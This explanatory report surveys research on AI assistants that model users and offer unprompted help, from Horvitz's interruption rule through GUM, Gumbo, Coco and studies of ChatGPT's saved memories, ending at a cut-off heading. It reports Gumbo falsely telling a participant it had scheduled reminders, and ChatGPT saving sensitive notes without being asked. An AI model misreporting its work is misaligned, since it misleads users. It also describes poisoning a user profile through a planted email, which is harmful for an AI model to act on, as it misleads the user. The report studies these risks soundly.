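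In 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of the Lumière prototype, the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was an animated paperclip. It covered up to thousands of goals in each program but left out most of the prototype's modeling of the individual user. It kept no lasting profile and did not estimate the user's skill. It used only a few simple, recent actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. It also left out the prototype's calculation of whether the user wanted help, and showed the model's guesses only when the user asked for them. On this account, the interruptions people remember the Assistant for can't have come from Lumière's probabilities.

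### When to interrupt

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a general rule for deciding when to act without being asked. He applied it in Lookout, a program that read a user's email, estimated whether a message would make them want to schedule something, and offered to open the calendar. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, *B* the benefit of wanted help and *C* the cost of unwanted help, then

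expected value of helping = p × B − (1 − p) × C

With a benefit of 4 and a harm of 6, the expected value of acting is 10p − 6, so the system should act only when it is more than 60% confident. This assumes that staying silent does no harm. If missing a chance to help does 2 units of harm, the threshold falls to 50%. If silence is harmless but the user is concentrating on something else and an interruption does 16 units of harm, the threshold rises to 80%.

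The system can also ask whether the person wants help. A question is usually worth less than immediate help to someone who wants it, but it is less annoying to someone who doesn't. Suppose asking has a value of 3 in the first case and −1 in the second, while acting keeps its original values of 4 and −6. The system should then stay silent when the probability that the person wants help is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 83%, and act without asking when it is higher. Lookout let users set both thresholds. It also waited longer before offering help with a long message, because Horvitz had found that people wanted time to read it first.

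The rule works only if the assistant's probabilities are well calibrated. An assistant that is 70% confident but correct 40% of the time will act, and will lose an average of 2 points each time.

### How a General User Model works

Lumière's designers had to define every problem and sign of trouble by hand. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) replaced this work with language models in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*. Their General User Model, or GUM, takes any text or images, such as emails or screenshots, and writes a profile of the user in plain English, with a confidence score for each statement.

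GUM first screens its input for privacy. A model that can read images turns the screenshots into text, and a language model then decides whether GUM may use it. The decision is based on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, under which sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting. Patients expect a doctor to write down their symptoms, but not to send them to an employer. GUM looks up what it has stored about the user's habits, then identifies what kind of information the text contains, whom it concerns and who would receive it. If a professor who has never shared login details types a banking password, GUM should discard the text.

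In the second step, a language model explains what the user seems to be doing and proposes a statement about the user. It rates its confidence in the statement from 1 to 10 and gives a decay score, which determines how quickly the statement loses weight. Shaikh and colleagues found that asking the model for a confidence rating worked better than using the probabilities it assigned to its own words, which tended to be too high.

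The third step searches for earlier statements on the same subject, and a language model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated. In the last step, the model revises the old statements in light of the new one. One example concerns the paper's first author:

| | Statement | Confidence | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 | 4 |
| New | User messaged ice cream recipes to colleague during a meeting | 6 | 2 |
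| Revised | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 | 1 |

The revised statement is stronger than either of the others, and GUM gives it full confidence. Under Bayes' rule, if two independent observations would each raise a probability from 50% to 60%, together they raise it to only 69%. GUM's language model writes a new number without doing this calculation, and that number may be too high or too low.

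### How old statements lose weight

When GUM searches its statements, it favours recent ones:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

A higher decay score makes a statement fade faster. (The paper's prose describes the score the other way round, with high scores for lasting facts, but the formula would make those facts fade first.) If the scores are rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1, a statement keeps this much of its relevance:

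| Decay score | After 1 day | After 1 week | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 45% | 0.4% | almost none |
| 1.0 | 14% | almost none | almost none |

Even at the lowest score, relevance falls by three quarters within a week. A user's remark in March that she doesn't fly would have practically no weight by June, unless something later led the system to restate it. Applications can switch off the decay when they search, which would make sense for lasting preferences.

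### Accuracy and calibration

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on email. Eighteen people, most of them from a university, let the system process their last 200 messages. Each person then judged 30 statements the systems had made about them, ten from the full system and ten from each of two simpler versions. One simpler version could revise statements but not search for related ones, and the other could do neither.

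Calibration was measured with the *Brier score*, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The last column shows how often people preferred a version's statements to another version's.

| Version | Accurate | Brier score | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| No retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
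| No retrieval or revision | 74% | no confidence scores | 42% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the measurable gains were in calibration and in which statements people preferred. Accuracy is also an easy test to pass, because a system can make obvious statements, such as that someone uses a computer.

Giving every statement 50% confidence would produce a Brier score of 0.25, so the confidence scores of the version without retrieval were worse than none. The full system did much better, but giving every statement 76% confidence, its average accuracy, would have scored 0.18. Its confidence scores therefore added little information beyond that average, though they were still useful at the top of the scale, where every statement with the highest confidence was correct. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which under Horvitz's rule makes an assistant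 miss chances to help. That is usually less annoying than unwanted interruptions.

### Five days with Gumbo

Gumbo is an assistant that uses GUM to offer help before anyone asks. Whenever GUM produces a new statement, Gumbo generates five suggestions and estimates how likely the user is to value each one, how much a good suggestion would help, and how much a bad or missed one would hurt. It then applies Horvitz's rule. Because the rule evaluates each suggestion separately, it can approve too many at once, so Gumbo shows at most one a minute. Gumbo also starts on the suggested work if it can do so without irreversible effects. For example, after the first author received a wedding invitation, Gumbo looked for a place to rent a suit within his budget, but it would not have placed an order.

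Five people tried Gumbo for five days. It only watched their screens on the first day, then made suggestions on the other four. Participants judged 79% of the sampled statements about them accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that would result from assigning every statement 50% confidence. Shaikh and colleagues describe the statements as calibrated because the errors came from underconfidence, but the confidence scores would have been a poor guide for an assistant deciding which statements to trust.

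Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One person received a plan for moving house that accounted for her roommate, their budget and the moving date, although half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. For instance, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders when it had no access to notifications.

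Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system. All five knew the researchers or knew someone who did, so they were not typical users. One said he would never have installed it without that connection.

### Privacy breaches, phishing and unwelcome truths

In the email study, participants flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements as breaches of their privacy expectations. Two came from someone who was surprised to see friends mentioned by name. Another participant, who flagged three, described a statement based on a phishing email (a fraudulent message designed to trick the recipient). GUM had wrongly inferred, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in the subject of the email.

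Lumière learned only from what users did, but a system that observes the screen also picks up what other people send them. An attacker could therefore add a false preference to someone's profile by emailing them, and every application that used the profile might act on it. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character.

In the five-day trial, the privacy check also wrongly let GUM save inferences about sensitive topics because the participant had looked at them and discussed them with others. This misapplies contextual integrity, under which telling a friend something doesn't give anyone else permission to record it. An assistant that keeps notes only on its own chats can also store sensitive details, but the user chose to type them. GUM's privacy check also runs after a model has read the screen, so it protects the stored profile but doesn't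 keep private material from the model. In both studies, the models ran on the researchers' servers.

Some true statements were unwelcome. GUM inferred from one person's occasional food orders that they valued convenience and were willing to pay for it. A participant said a statement like this wasn't wrong but felt "kind of weird" to see in writing. In the five-day trial, one person felt validated when GUM identified unread email as a source of their stress, while another found its statements judgmental. A third would have hidden statements about their abilities, even true ones. Hiding them would spare the user's feelings, but Gumbo would still use them to decide where the user needed help, and the user couldn't correct them.

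### Predicting what someone will do next

A prediction about behaviour can be checked by waiting to see what the user does, whereas GUM's statements have to be checked by asking the user. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used such checks to train a model called LongNAP on a month of phone use by 20 people in 2021. Another model turned 1.9 million screenshots, covering about 1,800 hours, into some 360,000 short descriptions of actions.

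LongNAP predicts a person's next eight actions from their last 16. It first writes a short guess about what is going on, which it uses to search its notes on the person's past behaviour. It then revises the guess and makes its prediction. If someone has just received critical reviews of a paper, and the notes show that they usually divide up work over the messaging service Slack, LongNAP would predict that they open Slack and message their co-authors. During training, a Gemini model compares each prediction with what the person really did and gives a reward from 0 to 1 for similarity. LongNAP keeps the reasoning behind its best predictions as notes for later.

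A separate LongNAP model was trained on each person's first two weeks of data and tested on the fourth week. The models scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, Gemini with access to similar past actions. The same Gemini judge provided the rewards and the test scores, so LongNAP may have learned to make predictions that this judge scores highly. However, when two of the researchers compared predictions by hand, they preferred LongNAP's to those of other methods 79% of the time. When a single model was trained on ten people and tested on five others, its advantage over Gemini fell to 13%.

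Training on an individual's data improved results much more for some people than for others. One participant used their phone almost entirely for online surveys, and LongNAP scored 0.46 for them, barely better than Gemini's 0.42. For another, who looked at houses by day and used social media at night, LongNAP scored 0.39 and Gemini 0.24, perhaps because the person had regular habits that a few recent actions didn't reveal.

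The judge scored about 17% of LongNAP's predictions as at least half right, meaning that they had the main actions but missed some details. This is respectable, since a person could do thousands of things next. To measure confidence, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues had LongNAP make 20 predictions and checked how similar they were. In the 10% of cases where the predictions were most similar, 26% were at least half right. An assistant that offered to carry out those actions would be far below the 60% threshold and could barely justify asking a question.

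LongNAP may also correctly predict an action that the user doesn't want help with. The researchers give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want an assistant that makes procrastinating easier. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, LongNAP learns from both the considered self and the impulsive self without distinguishing between them.

### Inferring motives from behaviour

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer why people do things. Its system starts with plain observations, for example that a student asked ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretical and then rejected the result as pretentious. A language model groups a day's observations and writes an insight about each group, then does the same with the insights from several days. One observation can support several insights. The system concludes that this student wants to show theoretical sophistication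 but worries about seeming inaccessible.

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and rated insights about themselves alongside statements from GUM. Ratings ran from −3 to 3:

| | Behavior Latticing | GUM |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth was large and statistically significant. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.08), but the study was too small for this to show that the insights were as accurate as GUM's statements. Zhao and colleagues had expected some loss of accuracy, because interpretation is riskier than description.

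Another 12 people tried an agent called Dawn, which uses the insights to choose what to propose, and compared its proposals with those of an agent that had only the facts of the task. For a student preparing a research presentation, the other agent proposed an outline. Dawn had inferred that the student used AI partly to cope with gaps in her knowledge, so it proposed a list of questions her committee might ask. Participants rated the two agents' proposals equally useful, at 4.87 out of 7, but thought Dawn's did more for their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84).

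The system sometimes read too much into behaviour. One participant had spent time cooking with friends, and the system presented this as a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't think this was bad, though the insight briefly made him wonder whether he cooked too much. The language model was instructed to look for observations that are "in tension", which may have contributed, since almost any two ways of spending an evening compete for time. Calling the cooking a problem also requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be derived from behaviour. Another participant took part during her spring break, and the insights she received described how she behaves on holiday.

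### Working out life goals with the user

Someone who compares house prices in another city and texts their partner about schools might be looking for a cheaper place to live, trying to give a growing family a stable home, or leaving a community where they no longer feel they belong. An AI system may never be able to tell which, even with more screenshots. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) therefore let the user take part in the inference.

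The Tempo system starts with 12 questions about the user's roles, routines and priorities. It then groups what happens on the screen into actions, actions into activities, and activities into long-term goals. Users can trace a goal back to the screenshots it was based on and reword, merge, move or remove anything that is wrong. Tempo treats these corrections as fixed from then on. In one case, it inferred from an author's messages about research paperwork that he wanted to build up his professional community. When he removed that activity, Tempo reassigned the messages to his research.

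Fourteen people used Tempo for a week before rating and editing their goals. They rated 80% of the goals accurate, compared with 79% for both a version without the questions and one that also lacked the levels in between. As with GUM, the extra parts helped on measures other than accuracy. With the questions, 87% of goals matched people's priorities, compared with 73% without them. The levels made the set of goals more representative of what people were working towards.

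The answers could also mislead Tempo. One participant had to point out that she was not becoming a software engineer. People found it easier to reject a wrong goal than to replace it, because they didn't always know the right one. One asked for a few alternatives to choose from.

Tempo also exposed two weaknesses in using people's own judgments to check this kind of system. Several participants accepted goals they found validating, without looking at the evidence. Sapkota and colleagues connect this to sycophancy and to the *Barnum effect*, the tendency to see a vague description of personality as uniquely true of oneself. The Barnum effect could have inflated the ratings in the Behavior Latticing study too. Being recorded also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, another resisted distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. A profile built from that week would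 describe how they wanted to behave, and they might well have agreed with it.

### Learning when to help on the user's own computer

Horvitz's rule needs someone to estimate the harms and benefits of an interruption. In *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), an assistant called Coco instead learns from the user's reactions. Coco runs a small model on the user's computer that monitors the screen, keeps a GUM-style profile and decides when to offer help. It treats a decision to offer help as right if the user accepts and wrong if they dismiss the offer. If it learned only from these reactions, it would soon stop offering help, so it also looks back for chances it missed, such as moments before the user got stuck or asked for help. It then rewrites its instructions or adjusts the model.

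One author reviewed what Coco had learned about him in a week. By the second day, it had learned that he would often welcome help when a "TODO" was visible. By the fifth, it offered help when he was filling in a "TODO" but not when he was scrolling through the document. By the seventh, it had also learned that he welcomed help with writing new text but preferred to add checked material himself.

Ten people used Coco for a week. Shao and colleagues measured its timing with an *F1 score*, which combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of wanted help that Coco offered. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. A system would score about 0.5 if half of its offers were welcome and it offered help on half of the occasions when people wanted it. The starting score was very low because six people received no helpful suggestion on the first day. The score also leaves out occasions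 when someone would have liked help but didn't ask for it. No comparison group used a version that didn't learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco.

In a larger test with four simulated users, the same model's F1 score rose from 0.19 to 0.48, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%. Nearly all the improvement came from two users, "automation first" and "eager hands-on". For a user who wanted help only when stuck, the score stayed at 0.39. Coco had mostly learned to offer help more often, which suits people who want a lot of it.

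During the week-long study, the screenshots and profiles stayed on participants' computers, and the researchers received only a record of which offers people accepted or dismissed and when they asked for help. Keeping the data there means users don't have to trust a company with a recording of everything on their screens, but it doesn't protect the profile from phishing emails or prevent friends' messages from being analysed on the user's computer.

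## What ChatGPT's memory recorded about 80 people

Unlike Coco, which keeps its profiles on the user's own computer, ChatGPT keeps its notes on OpenAI's servers, where outside researchers normally can't see them. But European law gives people the right to a copy of what a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT records of 80 people who had used this right and donated their copies to research. The participants, recruited through the site Prolific, had each used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. Nearly three quarters were men, and most lived in Europe or the United States.

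When ChatGPT saves a note, it sends a short text to an internal tool, "bio", which leaves a confirmation in the record. Dash and colleagues searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes belonging to 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 each. ChatGPT also uses the tool to revise its notes, so some of the 2,050 probably replaced earlier ones.

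The study covers only the notes this tool saved. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to use past conversations directly, and a language model can infer traits without saving them as notes. The 15 people without notes may therefore still have received personalised answers.

### Who started the notes

Only 84 of the notes (4%) followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a recognisable request. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because a keyword search misses requests phrased in other ways. The keywords Dash and colleagues list are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people mainly used another language. But even if the search missed four out of every five requests, ChatGPT would have saved about 80% of the notes without being asked.

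OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". When Dash and colleagues consulted OpenAI's longer memory guide in January 2026, it opened with a similar description but added that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request. Saving details unprompted was therefore consistent with the published rules, but someone who read only the first description would expect ChatGPT to save only what they asked it to.

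ChatGPT told people when it saved something. In a test by Dash and colleagues, the message "I prefer work life balance" produced a notice reading "Updated saved memory", with a link for managing saved memories. The study didn't measure how often people noticed these notices or followed the link.

### What the notes contained

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label every note and checked samples of the labels by hand. Two of the researchers labelled the same notes independently, which shows how far people agree with each other as well as with the model:

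| The note contains | Share of notes | Share of people with notes | Agreement between people | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 28% | 91% | 88% | 74% |
| Specially protected data | 7% | 54% | (same check) | (same check) |
| Someone's mental state | 52% | 97% | 96% | 93% |

The first two rows use categories from European data protection law. Names and details of someone's economic, social or cultural identity were the most common personal data. Specially protected data includes religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and health. In this category, 61% of the notes were about health.

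The labels for these two rows are not very reliable. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time, and if 28% of notes contain personal data, labelling every note "no personal data" would be right 72% of the time. The check covered just 100 notes, all in English. The figures are good enough to show that such notes are common, but a more careful count could differ by many percentage points.

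According to OpenAI's guide in January 2026, the company had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues conclude that practice differs from this policy. The 28% figure is weak evidence for that, because most people wouldn't call a name or an occupation sensitive. The 7% figure is better evidence, because it amounts to about 144 notes and the search found only 84 requests to remember anything. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive information such as health or religion, about 60 of those notes would have been saved without a request. This estimate depends on the uncertain labels, and some of the notes may be older than the policy.

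### Mostly preferences, few beliefs

Dash and colleagues labeled mental states using seven categories from research on theory of mind in young children, and a note could belong to several. Of the notes that described a mental state, 73% described desires, which included preferences and goals. Intentions appeared in 16%, emotions in 14%, beliefs in 11%, knowledge in 7%, perceptions in 7% and non-literal language in 2%, such as a user's remark that their hair looked like a basket of bananas.

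The 52% figure covers very different kinds of notes. One recorded a "fear of failure" about career decisions, which most people would consider private. But "User prefers work-life balance" also counts, and so would a preference for short answers. Only 14% of these notes described emotions, or about 7% of all notes.

Beliefs were rarer still, at about 6% of all notes, and the category was broad. One example was a note that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little access to doctors and little money. This describes a habit and its causes, not something the user believes to be true. ToM-SWE's notes had the same gap.

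Dash and colleagues point out that ChatGPT mostly saved lasting information, such as goals, and seldom saved passing feelings. This fits OpenAI's stated aim and is sensible given how stable people's preferences were over two years in Kirk and colleagues' study. But the notes alone can't show that ChatGPT was selecting for lasting information, because people may tell it what they want more often than how they feel.

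### What the 84% figure measures

According to the paper's abstract, 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what the user wrote. The number measures something else. For each note, Dash and colleagues calculated what share of its words also appeared in the user's earlier material, and 84% is the average of those shares. It also depends heavily on what counts as earlier material:

| Compared with | Average overlap |
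|---|---|
| The message that triggered the note | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier notes from the conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus notes from all past conversations | 84% |

The last two rows compare ChatGPT's notes partly with other notes it wrote. One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Only one of the note's three words appears in the request, so the overlap is a third. If ChatGPT had earlier saved "User likes hiking", the words "user" and "likes" would also match, and the overlap would rise to 100% without any more evidence about Nirvana.

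GPT-4o separately judged how well the conversation supported each note, on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. At these rates, the average person with notes had about three that were weakly supported or unsupported.

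Some of those notes were probably correct, because participants had sometimes uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. For example, one person asked for a cover letter and attached a file, and ChatGPT saved a name that didn't appear in the message. GPT-4o could also rate false notes too highly, because it could count earlier notes as evidence. If ChatGPT saved something false in March and repeated it in June, the second note could get the top rating.

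Neither measure shows whether the notes were true. Dash and colleagues compared them with the conversations but didn't report asking the participants whether they were true, so the 77% isn't comparable with the 76% of GUM's statements that users judged accurate. A note can also be faithful to the conversation but misleading. One participant asked ChatGPT to give somebody, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting occupation. ChatGPT recorded that this person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. Nothing in the note would indicate to a model reading it months later that the person was invented.

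### From a request to a trait

GPT-4o rated the Nirvana note as weakly supported. That may be too harsh, since most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably do like Nirvana. But the person could have been making a playlist for a friend or writing about 1990s music. This is the problem of preference attribution again. A system could reconsider its interpretation later if it kept the original message, but the note "User likes Nirvana" includes neither the request nor any doubt about what it meant.

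GUM at least attaches a confidence score to each statement. ChatGPT's notes have none in the examples that Dash and colleagues publish, so a guess looks like something the user said. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, there is only a 35% chance that all ten guesses in a profile are right, and nothing in the profile shows which ones to doubt. A note such as "Asked for bands like Nirvana" would be almost as short and would leave the inference to a later model.

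A wrong guess about music does little harm. Inferring a trait from a request is more serious when a woman asks about diabetes symptoms on behalf of her mother and the assistant records that she is worried about having it herself. Later answers about food, exercise or insurance could then assume an illness she doesn't have. Memory can also make an assistant more likely to agree with its user.

### Rewording a question before sending it

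Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less revealing version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool uses open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters. They learn the task from ten examples in the prompt or from further training on about 87 examples, all from five users.

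The researchers judged 78% of the best model's predicted notes very similar to the real ones after further training, and 84% when the prompt included examples. They then had the tool predict a note for every message, including messages from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of notes with personal data rose only from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The number of notes would grow much more, since the conversations contained 22,971 messages. This suggests that ChatGPT protected people's privacy mainly by saving few notes, and less by choosing harmless ones. The evidence is indirect, because the tool had learned from ChatGPT's own choices.

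The rewording seemed to work in a small test with about 36 questions. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the new versions less revealing, and the researchers considered the answers still useful about nine times in ten. But they had chosen questions that triggered a note the first time they appeared, without a long conversation behind them. Questions that depend on personal details are harder to reword. In one example, a woman listed her weight, her symptoms and a high blood sugar result. One reworded version was a general question about how to tell whether a user has diabetes from "their personal data and symptoms". It included none of those details, so ChatGPT would have no test result to interpret.

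Rewording also defeats the purpose of memory, since an assistant that receives only general questions will give general answers. The tool is most useful when personal details wouldn't change the answer, as with the question about strategies for quitting cannabis.

### How memory works in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory has changed since these notes were saved. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process now reads many conversations and writes a combined account of the user, which it revises as time passes. After a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The old notes lacked this kind of updating and often went stale. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results:

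| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These gains are large, but as OpenAI describes the tests, they check whether ChatGPT correctly uses the information it has about someone. A system that recommended grunge to the person who asked about Nirvana could do well on them even if that person doesn't like grunge.

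The new design is also harder to inspect. The old list showed every saved note, so a user could find "User likes Nirvana" and delete it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the current summary as a high-level view that may omit details. ChatGPT can list sources, such as an old chat or an email, below a personalised answer, but this list may also be incomplete. Some users can switch back to the old notes.

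Claude's memory is closer to ChatGPT's old list. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Memory is on by default for individual accounts, but Claude saves sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics only if the user turns on a setting for them, and a notice then appears each time it saves one. Claude never saves certain details, including criminal history and immigration status, even when a user asks it to.

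Gemini builds what Google calls "personalised insights" from past chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says these may draw on sensitive information from the conversations. Users can also connect other Google services to let Gemini learn from their email, photos, searches and YouTube history, which makes it more like GUM than like a saved list of notes.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
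| What users can inspect | Summary that may omit details | Every saved topic | Editable summary |
| Sensitive topics | Can appear if the user shares them | Off unless the user turns them on | Memory may use them |
| Effect of deleting a chat | A separate saved note may remain | Saved topics remain | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise |

Deleting something completely takes several steps in all three systems. A ChatGPT user has to delete the saved note and the original chat, then check the summary, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject. Google warns that a fact Gemini got from a connected service can return unless the user both deletes the chats that mention it and disconnects the service. These steps are necessary because a model that can still read the source can draw the same conclusion again. But many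 people will assume that deleting a conversation also deletes what the assistant learned from it.

### Moving memory between assistants

Users can now take their profile to a new service. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt that users can give their old assistant to get a list of everything it has stored about them, in their own words where possible. They paste the answer into Claude, which turns it into memory entries. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and says that Claude may leave out personal details unrelated to work.

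Google offers the same method and also lets people upload their full chat history from another service, as Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch*. Google excluded Europe at first and extended the feature there later. It uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

A pasted list contains the old assistant's conclusions without the conversations behind them, so Claude or Gemini would receive "User likes Nirvana" as a fact even if it was wrong. The list may also contain new errors, because one language model writes it and another condenses it. However, the user can read the list before pasting it and remove anything wrong or private. An uploaded history includes the original request, so the new assistant can reach its own conclusion, but the user has to hand over every conversation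 in the file.

### European law on inferred traits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on an exam script, the EU Court of Justice ruled that this can include opinions and assessments. "User likes Nirvana" is therefore personal data if OpenAI can link it to the account's owner, even if it is false. By this definition, nearly all of the 2,050 notes would qualify. GPT-4o classified only 28% as personal data because it was instructed to treat general facts that don't identify anyone, such as a language preference, as non-personal.

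The participants obtained their records by using their right to a copy of their personal data. People also have the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Correcting a preference should be simple, since the user usually knows best whether they like a band, but correction is harder when a summary omits the statement that needs correcting.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or certain other traits. A company may not use such data without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent. In August 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that this protection also covers data that reveals these traits indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An authority published part of each declaration online,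 and this could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which readers could infer the declarant's sexual orientation.

The Court went further in two later rulings. In 2023 it held, in a case against Meta, that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even though a customer may be buying for someone else. An assistant's note about diabetes could likewise have special protection even if the user was asking for her mother. The 7% figure mostly covers notes that state a protected trait, so it may miss some that reveal one indirectly. The rulings don't settle how strong the link between the information and the trait has to be, which matters because with enough effort one could infer something about a person's health or religion from almost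 any shopping list.

Anthropic's separate setting for sensitive topics fits the requirement for explicit consent fairly well, because the user has to turn it on. Google names consent as its legal basis for Gemini's memory in the EU and the UK, but heise's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported in spring 2026 that the memory setting was on by default. Under the GDPR, silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent, so a default alone wouldn't be enough, though Google may ask for agreement elsewhere or may have changed the setting since.

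In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several changes to the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited the extra protection to data that directly reveals a trait, which would have undone the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left this out of its proposal. The proposal would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret that phrase, companies might be able to refuse people who request their records to donate them to researchers.

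## Guessing age, sex, education and income from chat

An assistant can guess at traits such as a user's age and income from the current conversation, even if the user has deleted every saved note. Someone who asks how to revise for an exam is more likely to be young, and someone who asks about insuring a second home is more likely to be rich. A language model that has learned these associations may adjust its answers without storing anything that the user could find and delete.

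### Reading a guess from a model's activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside Llama 2 Chat 13B, a Meta model from 2023, for guesses about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper class).

Each layer of this model represents each token of a conversation as a list of 5,120 numbers, its activations. Chen and colleagues added an unfinished sentence to the end of a conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. They then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

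P(user belongs to the group) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

Here *x* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights, and σ is the function the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a difference in reward into a choice probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for, for example, conversations with women and low for the others. The probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so it works only if they already contain the information in a simple form.

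Chen and colleagues found no public collection of chats labelled with users' age, sex, education and income, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations with users from each group. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

Asking the model directly worked much less well. When the user asked, Llama declined to guess their gender in 88% of conversations. In one conversation that Chen and colleagues examined layer by layer, the middle layers favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode it. A model's refusal to guess is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't inferred an answer.

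### Changing the guess and the answer

Researchers can also use a probe's weights to change the guess. Adding a positive multiple of the weights to the activations raises the probe's total while the user's words stay the same. Suppose there were only two activations, 1 and 2, and the weights for "lower class" were 0.6 and −0.8. The total would be 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which σ turns into a probability of 27%. Adding four times the weights changes the activations to 3.4 and −1.2, which raises the total to 3 and the probability to 95%. The later layers then use the changed activations.

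Chen and colleagues did this in ten layers for every token of the answer. They used a second set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's message, because these probes changed the answers more reliably, though they were slightly less accurate.

In one test, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii, and the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. When Chen and colleagues shifted the model's activations towards low socioeconomic status, it falsely said there were no direct flights. Recommending a cheaper connecting flight to someone with little money would be ordinary personalisation. Denying that direct flights exist takes the choice away, and a user who didn't know about them couldn't tell that anything was missing.

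Another test question asked for three car brands. After a shift towards the upper class, the model greeted the user with "Good day to you, sir/madam" and listed Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. After a shift towards the lower class, it named no brands and gave general advice about budgets and fuel.

For each attribute, Chen and colleagues asked the model 30 questions, shifted its activations in opposite directions to get two answers to each, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which group. GPT-4 matched them correctly 93–100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations can therefore control the answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much they do so in normal use. Chen and colleagues picked a strength that worked well on a few trial questions, and ordinary conversations may never move the activations that far.

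### Whether the probes found a user model

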